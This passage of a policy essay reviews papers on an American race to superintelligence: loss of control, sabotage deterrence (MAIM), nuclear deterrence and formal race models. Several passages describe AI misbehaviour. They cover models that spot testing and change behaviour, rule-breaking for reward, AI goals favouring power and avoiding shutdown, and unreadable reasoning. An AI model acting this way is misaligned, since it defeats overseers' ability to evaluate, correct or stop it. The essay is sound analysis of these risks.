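**Riskier methods.** Katzke and Futerman say that governments might choose faster and more dangerous ways to build superintelligence. For example, a project might let its models reason in a code that no human can read, because this is quicker than reasoning in English. They assert this more than they argue for it. Rendall and colleagues offer some support, saying that AGI is faster and easier to build without regard for safety. They also quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who fear that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was falling behind.

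Developers who want to be careful may also disagree about what is safe. Suppose five projects each estimate the danger of training a new model, and four decide to wait. The fifth goes ahead because its estimate is the lowest, and the lowest of five estimates is quite likely to be too low. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. A national project could merge the American projects but not those in other countries.

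An AI that acts by itself is usually faster than one that waits for permission. Katzke and Futerman expect that a superintelligence built for a decisive advantage would be an agent that pursues goals on its own, though they mostly assume this rather than show it. The assumption is plausible in cyberwarfare, where a side that waits for human approval may lose. It is less obvious in weapons research, since an AI could design a missile defence and leave people to decide whether to build it.

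**The wrong goals.** Developers of such an agent have to specify what they want, and the agent has to learn that goal rather than another. Here Katzke and Futerman rely on existing alignment research. An AI trained to keep a military network running might learn to keep it running for its owners, or to keep it running whatever they want. It would behave the same way in training with either goal, so the developers would discover the difference only when they tried to switch the network off. Many different goals would also give an AI reason to gain power and avoid being shut down, because doing so would help it achieve them.

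Rendall and colleagues cite evidence from existing systems. Leading models can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour. Some have knowingly broken rules to obtain a reward, and the authors cite investigations of the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. This is evidence that developers can fail to control what a model pursues, but much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would try to take over. On the takeover question, the authors quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either way.

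A secret project would get less outside scrutiny and lose the help of most of the world's researchers. In a shorter version of the argument, *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Katzke and Futerman say that secrecy would prevent the open research and broad collaboration that hard technical problems need. Rendall and colleagues add that racing would make it harder for Americans and Chinese to work together on safety.

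A secret project could still have internal critics, and the legal protection that Harris and Harris propose for dissenting researchers would help. But outsiders couldn't repeat the project's tests, and the internal critics would work for managers who had orders to win. None of the papers measures how much these limits on criticism would matter.

**No ability to stop.** The project might discover in time that its AI was dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain why this might not help, using a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. It compares the capability of the AI a developer has built with the highest level of capability the developer could handle safely. The developer is safe as long as its AI stays below that level. Researchers can try to raise the level or measure how close the AI is to it, but if the AI reaches it, the developer has to be able to stop, which Carlsmith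 calls capability restraint.

Much safety research is measurement. Researchers test whether models can deceive people, audit them for hidden goals and forecast what future models will do. If a project can't stop no matter what the tests show, most of that work loses its value. This is the best argument in the three papers that a race undermines safety, because it applies even to a project with a large and talented safety team.

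Aschenbrenner would answer that a lead is what lets a project stop. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear how this was supposed to work. Aschenbrenner assumed that China would not attack first, that the United States could then intimidate or disarm it without unacceptable harm, and that the American government would care enough about alignment to slow down. Rendall and colleagues especially doubt the last assumption because, in their view, the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

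### If the AI obeys

A project that avoided war and kept control of its AI would still have to decide who gave the orders. Katzke and Futerman observe that an AI able to defeat China's army could also defeat any American institution that opposed the people running it, who might be the heads of one company, a project director or a few security officials. Aschenbrenner feared that a dictator with machines would no longer have to rely on soldiers who might refuse an order, and the same could be true of plotters in Washington.

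One remedy would be an AI that refused illegal orders, as a good soldier should. Its makers would have to give it constitutional principles that overrode its operators' instructions. Katzke and Futerman say that this would take work in political philosophy and institutional design as well as engineering, and that a race would leave little time for it. An AI that can refuse orders it thinks are illegal is also harder to correct when it is wrong about the law, a difficulty they don't discuss.

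They suspect that no superintelligence could be compatible with democracy, in which case the best possible outcome would be a kind of enlightened despotism. In the AI Frontiers version, they ask how Congress could oversee an agency that controlled a superintelligence, or how judges could enforce a ruling against it. *AGI and World Government*, a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, raises the possibility that the first AGI project would in effect become a world government after a large enough intelligence explosion.

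Aschenbrenner replies that American institutions would restrain a government better than anything restrains a company boss. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, quotes him as saying that "American checks and balances have held for over 200 years". The comparison with company bosses is a good one, but the historical record is less reassuring, because presidents and generals needed the cooperation of many other people throughout those 200 years.

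Harris and Harris, who want a national project, concede that traditional checks and balances were not designed for this situation. They propose something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group could use the AI unchecked. That model is odd because an American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent.

The best reply I know of is that Congress and the courts could have powerful AI too. In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher proposes that they use it to expand their oversight while people stay in charge. A congressional committee might have its own AI read every instruction officials gave the project's AI and bring the suspicious ones to its members. A court might do the same to check whether the government had obeyed a ruling. This would answer the question of how slow institutions could supervise a very fast one.

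Fisher's proposal would work only if Congress and the courts had AI nearly as good as the project's, from a source the project didn't control, before the project finished. A secret project with orders to win would be reluctant to share copies of its best model. The proposal therefore weakens the claim that superintelligence and democracy can't coexist more than it weakens the claim that a race would probably produce a superintelligence outside democratic control.

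Merging the labs to stop them racing one another would make this problem worse, because fewer people would control the result. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* finds it very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad overall, but tentatively concludes that it would be bad because it would concentrate power.

Concentrated power is one of several dangers that would remain after researchers solved alignment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. A misaligned AI could take over, people could misuse an aligned one, or a country could start a war to prevent a rival from getting AGI. A series of smaller disruptions could also add up until society collapsed. Finally, people could hand over more and more decisions to AIs that each followed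 instructions, until humans had little influence.

Alignment alone would remove only the first of these dangers. The others need laws, treaties and new institutions, and legislators can't work ten times faster just because AI research has sped up. Some of the dangers could also arise long after the first AGI, so winning the race would not necessarily make a country safe. This usefully corrects racers who think they need time only for alignment. It applies less to Aschenbrenner, who also worries about dictatorship but expects existing American institutions to cope.

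### When a government might race anyway

Katzke and Futerman describe war, loss of control and concentration of power as barriers that a country would have to get past one after another. Even fairly good odds at each would leave poor odds overall. If a project had an 80% chance of getting past each barrier, and the chances were independent, it would have about a 51% chance of getting past all three. (These numbers are only an illustration. The authors give none.)

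A government might still accept poor odds if the alternative was worse, as in an example from the paper. Suppose the United States thinks that if it builds a superintelligence, there is a 10% chance it will lose control of it, with human survival at stake. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, and that this would be equally bad for the United States whether or not China controlled it. A government that cared only about its own survival would go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%.

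The danger of a race therefore makes racing irrational only if the United States can also make it less likely that China will build a superintelligence. If an agreement reduced that chance from 20% to 5%, the same government should hold back. Katzke and Futerman think such agreements are possible because the two countries are in a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

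Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a country should race if it were certain that its opponent would race no matter what. They think such certainty is unrealistic, partly because a country that races gives its opponent a reason to do the same. This is reasonable as advice to a government deciding whether to start racing, but it would be less useful to a president with good intelligence that China had already begun.

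### How much there is to win

Katzke and Futerman accept throughout that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant this while describing the dangers of a race, then argue that such an advantage is less likely than racers think.

They imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. Racers seem to think that an AI at some level would give its owner control over everyone with a weaker AI, even one just a level behind. Perhaps, though, a country at level 30 could dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Winning would then require getting far ahead, which is much harder than just being ahead.

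It would be hard for a country to get far ahead of its rivals and make use of its lead. A follower can often catch up more cheaply than a leader can advance, for instance by training its own model on answers from the leader's model. It can also steal the leader's model. In 2025, AI companies were generally thought to be at the second or third of five levels of security, and only the fifth would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. A rival that couldn't steal the model could try to sabotage it. Even a country that did get far ahead might need years to manufacture enough weapons to use its lead, given how slowly robotics has progressed.

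Someone who expects an intelligence explosion will object that it could turn a small lead into an enormous one within months. The paper replies that such rapid progress would also make it more likely that no human controlled the result. An AI might then have a decisive advantage, but no country would. The paper does not claim to settle the matter, and only modestly lowers its estimate of what a lone racer would gain.

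This argument sits a little awkwardly with the rest of their case. If superintelligence would not give a decisive advantage, then China has less reason to attack an American project, and an AI that escaped might be easier to defeat. It would be a mistake to count the full danger of a decisive advantage against racing while also discounting the benefit because the advantage is unlikely. (The risk of a deliberate attack is a partial exception, since China might attack because it believed in the advantage, even if it was wrong.)

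The two arguments work better as alternatives. If the advantage is real, racing for it is as dangerous as Katzke and Futerman say, and if it isn't, coming second is tolerable and there is little need to hurry. A supporter of racing can answer that nobody knows which is true, and that even a 30% chance of Chinese domination is very important to avoid. I think that is a fair answer, and it means both sides have to compare probabilities that neither can estimate well.

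### Where the three papers disagree

The papers all conclude that the United States should not race, but they disagree about several of the reasons.

Rendall and colleagues are less confident than Katzke and Futerman that a race would lead to a deliberate attack. They expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. They also worry that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in war.

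The 2026 paper also has a different list of dangers. Its "triple risk" is losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. It mentions only briefly that an American monopoly could produce an American dictator, which is one of the three dangers in *The Manhattan Trap*. On loss of control, Rendall and colleagues go further than *The Manhattan Trap*, which took no position on its likelihood. They cite the 2023 survey of AI experts, in which 40% of researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or higher. They call loss of control uncertain but too serious to ignore.

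The largest disagreement is about China. Katzke and Futerman assume that rival governments understand what superintelligence could do. Both later papers express doubt that China is racing, relying on work by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that Americans had constructed most of the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues add that the US government has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under some conditions.

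If they are right about China, one of the premises of *The Manhattan Trap* is false for now, and a Chinese attack on an American project is less likely than that paper suggests. But the usual reason for racing is also much weaker. The danger would then be that American officials persuade China to enter a race it had not planned to join.

The authors also favour different responses. Katzke and Futerman favour an agreement not to develop superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build it on widely available hardware, so they put more hope in countries sharing alignment research with their rivals. They compare this to the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also prefer cooperation, but they consider a system in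 which each country threatens to sabotage any rival that gets too close to superintelligence. They are undecided because the threats could slow everyone down or start the war they were meant to prevent.

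## Deterring a monopoly instead of racing for one

The system of sabotage threats that left Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum undecided comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who had led the 2021 commission on AI, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They want the United States to stay competitive by using AI to strengthen its economy and armed forces, and to keep the most dangerous AI away from terrorists. But they think it should not try to be the only country with superintelligence, because its rivals would sabotage the attempt.

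### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

"Superintelligence Strategy" calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear attacks in the Cold War. Under MAIM, a rival would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack, the sabotage would have to come before the project succeeded.

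A government worried about a rival's AI project would start by spying to find out how far the project had got. It might then try sabotage that looked like an accident. A bribed engineer could tamper with the training data, or hackers could quietly spoil a training run so that the finished model performed poorly. If that failed, the government could openly launch cyberattacks on the power plants and cooling systems that a data centre needs. The next steps would be missile strikes on the data centres themselves and, in desperate circumstances, threats against targets unrelated to AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that sabotage is easy enough that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

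An American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would invite sabotage. China would take it as a sign that the United States wanted a monopoly, and its huge guarded site would be hard to hide from satellites. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* warns that rivals "would not stand idly by if a U.S. monopoly on power was imminent". Katzke and Futerman also expect sabotage but count it among the dangers of a race, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope the prospect of it will stop governments from starting one.

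Two months earlier, in January 2025, Wang had bought a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling Trump that "America must win the AI war". "Superintelligence Strategy" still calls for America to compete hard, but it rules out the kind of victory that Aschenbrenner wanted. Wang then joined Meta, where he runs a division called Superintelligence Labs.

In November 2026 Wang wrote on social media that superintelligence was arriving and that people might lose control of it, according to Common Dreams. He urged the industry to question whether superintelligence was inevitable and to leave its "default path". Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, objected that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or that governments should make it do so. Wang's worry had moved from losing to China, to the conflict that a bid for monopoly would cause, to losing control of the machines that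 Meta, his employer, was still building.

### What the threat needs in order to work

MAIM can deter a government only if its rival would notice an attempt to build superintelligence in time, could disable the project, and could survive the retaliation.

Governments would find it difficult to detect a rival's attempt to build superintelligence. Satellites could count missile silos, but a training run for a superintelligence might look much like one for the next commercial chatbot. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes two possible mistakes. A government might miss a breakthrough until it was too late, or it might take normal activity for a threat and sabotage it needlessly. Needless sabotage would also weaken deterrence, because a country gains little by holding back if its rivals attack its normal activity anyway.

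How much warning China would get depends on the speed of progress. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, thinks that if the step to superintelligence took months or years, China would probably have time to notice and respond. A large algorithmic breakthrough could leave it without warning, though he would be surprised to see one after years of fairly steady progress. Aschenbrenner thinks a very fast intelligence explosion would make a small lead decisive. If so, the fast progress that made a monopoly most valuable would also make MAIM least reliable.

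Even with perfect information, a government would not know when to act because, as Mazarr of RAND points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, there is no clear threshold for an attack. Suppose China announced that it would sabotage any project in which AI did most of the AI research. American managers could say that their engineers still made the important decisions, and Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe them. Mazarr also doubts that intelligence about such projects would be reliable or that threats to attack them would be credible. He would rather rely on mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience.

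The idea of bombing a data centre to prevent superintelligence predates MAIM. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an international moratorium in 2023 and said its members should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. David Abecassis, writing for himself in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), says such plans assume that rivals can monitor progress towards some level of capability, and that interrupting it there would prevent AI smarter than humans.

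The second assumption is doubtful because after a missile destroyed the chips, the researchers would still know how to train the model and might have a copy of it elsewhere. If they could start again in another data centre six months later, the attacker would have gained six months and would have to attack again, probably against better defences. Six months might be long enough to negotiate, or for the attacker to catch up, but the attack would have delayed the project without assuring its malfunction.

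The political scientist Karl Mueller considers what the attacker would risk. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that crippling America's extensive AI industry with physical attacks would take more than a few strikes with low casualties, and that American nuclear and conventional forces do much to deter large attacks. A country could hope to hide its part in a small act of sabotage, but small attacks may also do less damage. China might therefore be unable to stop the project without an attack large enough to risk war.

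The United States may also struggle to deter China from attacking its data centres. The obvious threat is an equal attack on Chinese ones, but Mueller notes that a country losing the race might be happy with this exchange, as a chess player would be to give up a rook for a queen. The United States would have to threaten something worse, and China might not believe it would follow through.

Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, answered their critics in September 2025 with *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers. They argue that building superintelligence would give states reasons to fight whether or not anyone adopted MAIM. They want to turn states' existing impulse towards sabotage into something more stable, partly by making clear what would provoke it. This is a good answer to the charge that they invented the danger, but it does less to show that the threat of sabotage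 would deter anyone, because a government can be tempted to sabotage a project and still be unable to stop it.

### Would China attack?

Governments sometimes start wars they are likely to lose. Mueller gives the example of Japan, whose leaders attacked in 1941 out of desperation because they could not accept the alternative. Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the race to AGI might feel the same way.

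Chinese officials might also see no need to fight. Mueller suggests that China could let the Americans reach AGI first, steal what it could, and expect to put the technology to better use. Sabotage would then damage the very thing China meant to copy. Chinese officials might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he, Delaney and Abecassis argue that powerful states may lack the foresight to consider aggressive measures against a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that national security officials will understand the stakes. They add that an AI allowed to design its own successors with almost no human oversight might escape everyone's control. Even America's allies would have reason to fear such a project. A government could therefore want to stop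 the project even if it didn't believe the project would make the United States invincible.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash, is the fullest study of whether the race makes war more likely. It sets out the variables that make a government more likely to attack a rising rival and applies them to AGI. The newsletter Import AI sums up the paper's answer as yes, if people believe in powerful AI. This creates a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because officials need to know how much AI could change the world, but telling them may increase the chance that one of them decides to attack.

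The same finding is awkward for MAIM, which works only if governments take superintelligence seriously enough to threaten each other over it. Some governments that take it that seriously may attack instead. Spying and deniable sabotage seem quite likely in a close race, since they are cheap and familiar. A missile strike on American soil seems unlikely unless Chinese leaders were convinced that they were about to lose everything and that the strike would prevent it. MAIM needs only a believable threat of such a strike, but Aschenbrenner's critics need to show a substantial risk that one would happen.

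### Why nuclear deterrents might survive

Whether China would lose everything depends largely on whether its nuclear weapons would still protect it. James Fearon, who wrote the chapter "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution" in the RAND and Perry World House collection, thinks they would.

He begins with North Korea. It has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but nobody can safely invade it because it has nuclear weapons, and the thousands of extra warheads in the American arsenal make no difference. Before 1945, a country that weak would have needed a powerful ally to protect it. Fearon says a conventional war is like a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can outbid the stronger one.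 So even if AGI made the American economy several times larger, the United States could not use that wealth to conquer China.

To change this, AI would have to make possible either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence.

A disarming first strike would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher, airborne bomber and buried cache, and destroy them at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the attack against the real target. If an attack had 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% reliable, all of them would work only 37% of the time (these numbers are an illustration, not Fearon's). Backup systems would improve the odds, but one surviving submarine could destroy several cities. Fearon also doubts that even a superintelligence could estimate its chances of success, because no data exist on attacks of this kind. He cites Edward Geist,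 who argues that combining readings from so many sensors may be beyond any possible computer, and that the defender can always add more decoys.

Hackers might instead disable the systems that carry launch orders. The disruption would only be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. The defender could also isolate those systems more thoroughly from outside networks and use printed tables of random codes. Aschenbrenner imagined swarms of tiny drones sabotaging the weapons themselves. Delaney considers whether such drones could block the missile launchers with small explosions, and thinks this is unlikely to succeed completely.

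A perfect defence would be harder still. Missiles can change course at random, which no amount of intelligence can predict. If defences could stop missiles anyway, a country could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities, perhaps along drug traffickers' routes, or release them from underwater drones near ports. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently partly because it worries about American missile defences. One colleague of Fearon's suggested that if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, Russia could keep its missile submarines in Lake Baikal.

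One can always reply that a superintelligence would find a way around each countermeasure. Fearon compares this to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they play. If we assume AI can do anything physics permits, he says, the only rational policy is to destroy all AI research everywhere at once. Racing would make no sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such a machine. He concedes that an AI able to control the minds of an enemy's leaders could defeat these defences, though there would then be more serious problems than nuclear weapons.

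His argument is strongest when both sides have time to adapt. He accepts that AGI could make a first strike against today's nuclear forces more likely to succeed, and that the measures to restore deterrence would be costly and sometimes dangerous. If an intelligence explosion took months, a country might not have time to hide more submarines or rebuild its command systems. But the attacker would also need time to build factories and train operators, and would have to finish before a frightened nuclear power could improve its defences.

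### What follows if Fearon is right

Racers would lose their main military reason for saying America must win, because even if America got superintelligence second, it could still destroy any country that tried to conquer it. Being ahead would still be useful. For example, Fearon thinks better targeting might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. That is a reason to want a general technological lead, which leaves room for delay when a model looks dangerous.

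Katzke and Futerman's case for expecting war also assumes that an American superintelligence would threaten China's survival. If it wouldn't, China would have much less reason to attack, and MAIM would lose its original purpose, since there would be no monopoly on power to prevent.

The risk of losing control of AI would remain, and Fearon says he has no considered view on it. Nuclear weapons deter governments because governments have cities to lose, but an AI that had escaped human control might not care about cities. Some of the obstacles he describes would also hinder such an AI, because it too would need factories and have to act on poor information. Still, other countries could reasonably want to stop a project they thought was about to lose control of its AI. That would justify a narrower version of MAIM, aimed at reckless projects.

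This assumes governments would agree with Fearon. Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whatever it can actually do, and Rendall and colleagues warn that even unfounded fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. If Fearon is right, one of the most useful things the nuclear powers could do is make their deterrents so obviously secure that nobody doubts them.

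Fearon worries more about individuals and small groups, who might use AGI to make biological weapons or to spread distrust until societies could no longer act together. The United States and China would both suffer from AI-designed diseases, so they share an interest in preventing them, as the superpowers did in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

### Whether speed could be safer

In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that faster progress could make war less likely. She starts from the security dilemma, in which one country arms to protect itself, others can't tell whether it means to attack, and they arm in response. The United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other between 1945 and 1962, and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Because AI is even harder to observe, Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when everyone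 suspects that rivals are close but can't be sure, and that it would be better to keep it short.

She also expects AGI to help once it arrives. Before a blockade, for instance, a government could use it to simulate how the other side would interpret the move and what might follow. If rivals used similar simulations, their forecasts might converge, which would make them less likely to start a war neither wanted.

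Kreps's argument depends on openness as well as speed. Governments and companies would have to reveal enough information, such as test results and how much computing power they used, for others to follow their progress. She admits that this creates a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that is open while its rival is secretive may put itself at a disadvantage. She hopes both sides could reveal a little at a time.

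Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, replies in the next chapter that the speed itself is the danger. The superpowers took many years to develop the ideas, hotlines and military contacts that made the Cold War fairly stable, but AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. He also describes a "flash war", like the stock market's 2010 flash crash, in which automated weapons react to one another and do great harm before any human understands what is happening. Fearon, too, finds it plausible that a shorter path to AGI would cause more panic.

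Kreps and Brundage differ partly because they expect AI to advance at different speeds. She assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while he predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress that Kreps would call fast might seem to Brundage like a welcome delay. The editors suggest that the disagreement depends partly on whether competition makes governments less willing to be open, and it is hard to see how an order to win could make them more willing.

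Reaching AGI might not end the uncertainty either, because each government would then wonder how close the other was to superintelligence and have less time to find out. At best, Kreps has made a case for fast development in public view. Aschenbrenner's project would be fast, but it would operate in strict secrecy at a guarded site.

### Riding it out

Racing and MAIM both depend on guesses about who will reach superintelligence and when. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy meant to avoid such guesses. They think an all-out race would itself endanger the United States. Their strategy is meant to get the country through the transition whoever is ahead, and to leave it as many choices as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

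The idea comes from the measures that made the nuclear rivalry more stable, such as weapons that could survive a first strike. Frelinger and Mueller propose making the American AI industry more resilient, so that a rival would gain little from sabotage, and developing defences against new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. Resilience might mean spreading computing power across many sites, some in allied countries, so that losing one would not stop the work.

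In his 2025 chapter, Mueller described the drawbacks of relying on protection. The country must pay for it in advance, it may slow AI development, and an attacker can look for whatever remains undefended. It also conflicts with MAIM, which works only if each side can disable the other's projects. Data centres that can ride out an attack make sabotage less tempting, but they also make a reckless project harder to stop. A government that mainly fears war should therefore prefer Rideout, while one that mainly fears a rival losing control of its AI has some reason to want data centres on both sides left vulnerable.

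A July 2026 analysis from RAND adds that resilience could be a way to compete. In some plausible futures, a country that lost the sprint to advanced AI could pull ahead later because it coped better with the accidents and disruption that followed. The benefit would be greatest if failures spread through power grids, supply chains and labour markets. Aschenbrenner would object that there may be no later competition if the winner can disarm everyone else. Putting resilience ahead of winning makes sense only if he is wrong, or if the United States might lose the sprint anyway.

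## Does competition reduce safety? Models and simulation games

Both sides depend on a claim about how developers behave under pressure. Critics say a race takes effort away from safety, and Aschenbrenner says a comfortable lead lets a project restore that effort. The mathematical model that Katzke and Futerman cite for the first claim also supports the second. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents this model, which describes an AI race simple enough to solve exactly.

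### The 2013 race

In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, which represents its talent and resources. It chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. For example, a team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.5 scores 0.3. A weaker team with capability 0.6 can beat it by cutting safety to 0.2, which gives a score of 0.4 but raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%.

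Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who builds the AI, and one with enmity 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A mandate to win means an enmity close to 1.

Each team's capability is random, spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, µ. Cutting corners on safety decides the race when µ is small but rarely changes who wins when µ is large, because the teams then differ so much in capability. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own, in three cases that differ in what the teams know.

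**No information.** No team knows any team's capability, including its own, so all n teams choose the same safety level, s. A team that cuts its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by 1/µ per unit of safety cut, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. But the cut also makes disaster more likely if the team wins, which happens one time in n. These effects balance when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is more than 1, every team keeps full safety. Two teams with enmity 1 and µ = 1 would each choose a safety level of 0.5.

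**Private information.** Each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. In the same two-team race this is half its capability, so a team with capability 0.9 chooses 0.45 and a team with capability 0.2 chooses 0.1. The most capable team still wins, so the danger comes from races in which every team is weak. Extra teams can make the race safer if µ is large, because at least one of them is likely to be strong.

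**Public information.** Everyone knows everyone's capability. The top team always wins, and its safety depends on how far it is ahead of the second.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams in their model are always safest when they have no information. Whether private or public information is the next safest depends on the enmity between teams. When enmity is highest, private information is generally safer, which is a point in favour of the secrecy Aschenbrenner advocates.

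### Why a lead buys safety

The result for public information takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap d and keeps safety s. To overtake, the second team must cut its own safety below s − d. It would then win, and succeed with a probability of just under s − d. If it accepts defeat, the leader succeeds with probability s, which the second team values at (1 − e)s. It will accept defeat as long as

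(1 − e)s ≥ s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can keep without tempting the second team to overtake. It therefore follows Armstrong and colleagues' rule and sets its safety level at min(1, d/e), which is d/e capped at full safety.

With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader keeps safety at 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. With the same gap and enmity of 0.4, it keeps safety at 0.5. The second team could then win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, but it would gain nothing, because it already values the leader's 50% chance of success at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

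Aschenbrenner and his critics can both use this formula. Doubling the leader's lead lets it keep twice as much safety, up to the maximum, while doubling enmity halves the safety it can keep. A government that doubled its lead but also persuaded both countries that second place was intolerable could end up with the same level of safety as before.

The formula also assumes that the leader knows the risk precisely and gains nothing by winning by a wide margin, so it spends its whole spare lead on safety. Rendall and colleagues, who are critics of Aschenbrenner, doubt that an American government would do the same.

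### Merging the racers

Armstrong and colleagues suggest making a race safer by merging teams and building trust between them. A national project would merge the American companies, but it might also turn a commercial rivalry into a contest between states. The figures below, which do not appear in the 2013 paper, use its formulas to compare the two effects roughly. They are illustrative and assume that capability is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

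| Average safety of the winner | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

With public information, five companies with enmity 0.5 have an average safety of about 0.33. If they merge into two projects and enmity stays the same, safety rises to 0.58, because the average gap between first and second place doubles from one sixth to one third. But if nationalising the race also doubles enmity to 1, safety falls back to about 0.33. In the other two information cases, merging still produces a small gain in safety when enmity doubles.

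The comparison treats a merged project as no more capable than a single company. If three American companies merged into one project and two Chinese companies into another, and each project was as good as its best member, both would likely be strong, and the average gap between them would be only 0.25. At enmity 1, that means safety of 0.25, which is lower than before the merger. Aschenbrenner would expect a much larger gap. Nobody has measured enmity in any of these races, so the doubling is only a guess at what nationalising the race might do.

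### When a lead or safety research does not help

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins. Research is less predictable, so *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. "Decisiveness" is how reliably a slightly better score wins. With unlimited decisiveness, the 2023 model gives the same public-information formula as the 2013 model.

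A race is usually more dangerous when it is more decisive, meaning that a smaller advantage is enough to win. States are then strongly tempted to give up some safety to get ahead. Few do so when luck matters a lot, because it hardly improves their chance of winning. Aschenbrenner believes a few months could decide everything, which is close to a highly decisive race.

Luck also makes the second team's carelessness matter, because that team sometimes builds the AI, whereas in the 2013 race it never wins and its carelessness is only a threat. In the limiting case, the second team's safety is only (1 − e) times the leader's, where e is enmity. With a gap of 0.2, that is 0.3 at enmity 0.4 and zero at enmity 1.

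Emery-Xu and colleagues also qualify the 2013 finding about information. Openness can persuade a state that is far behind to stop cutting corners on safety, but two states that learn they are close may race harder. In the model, the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. This partly supports Kreps's case for developing AI in public view, as long as luck plays a large part in who wins.

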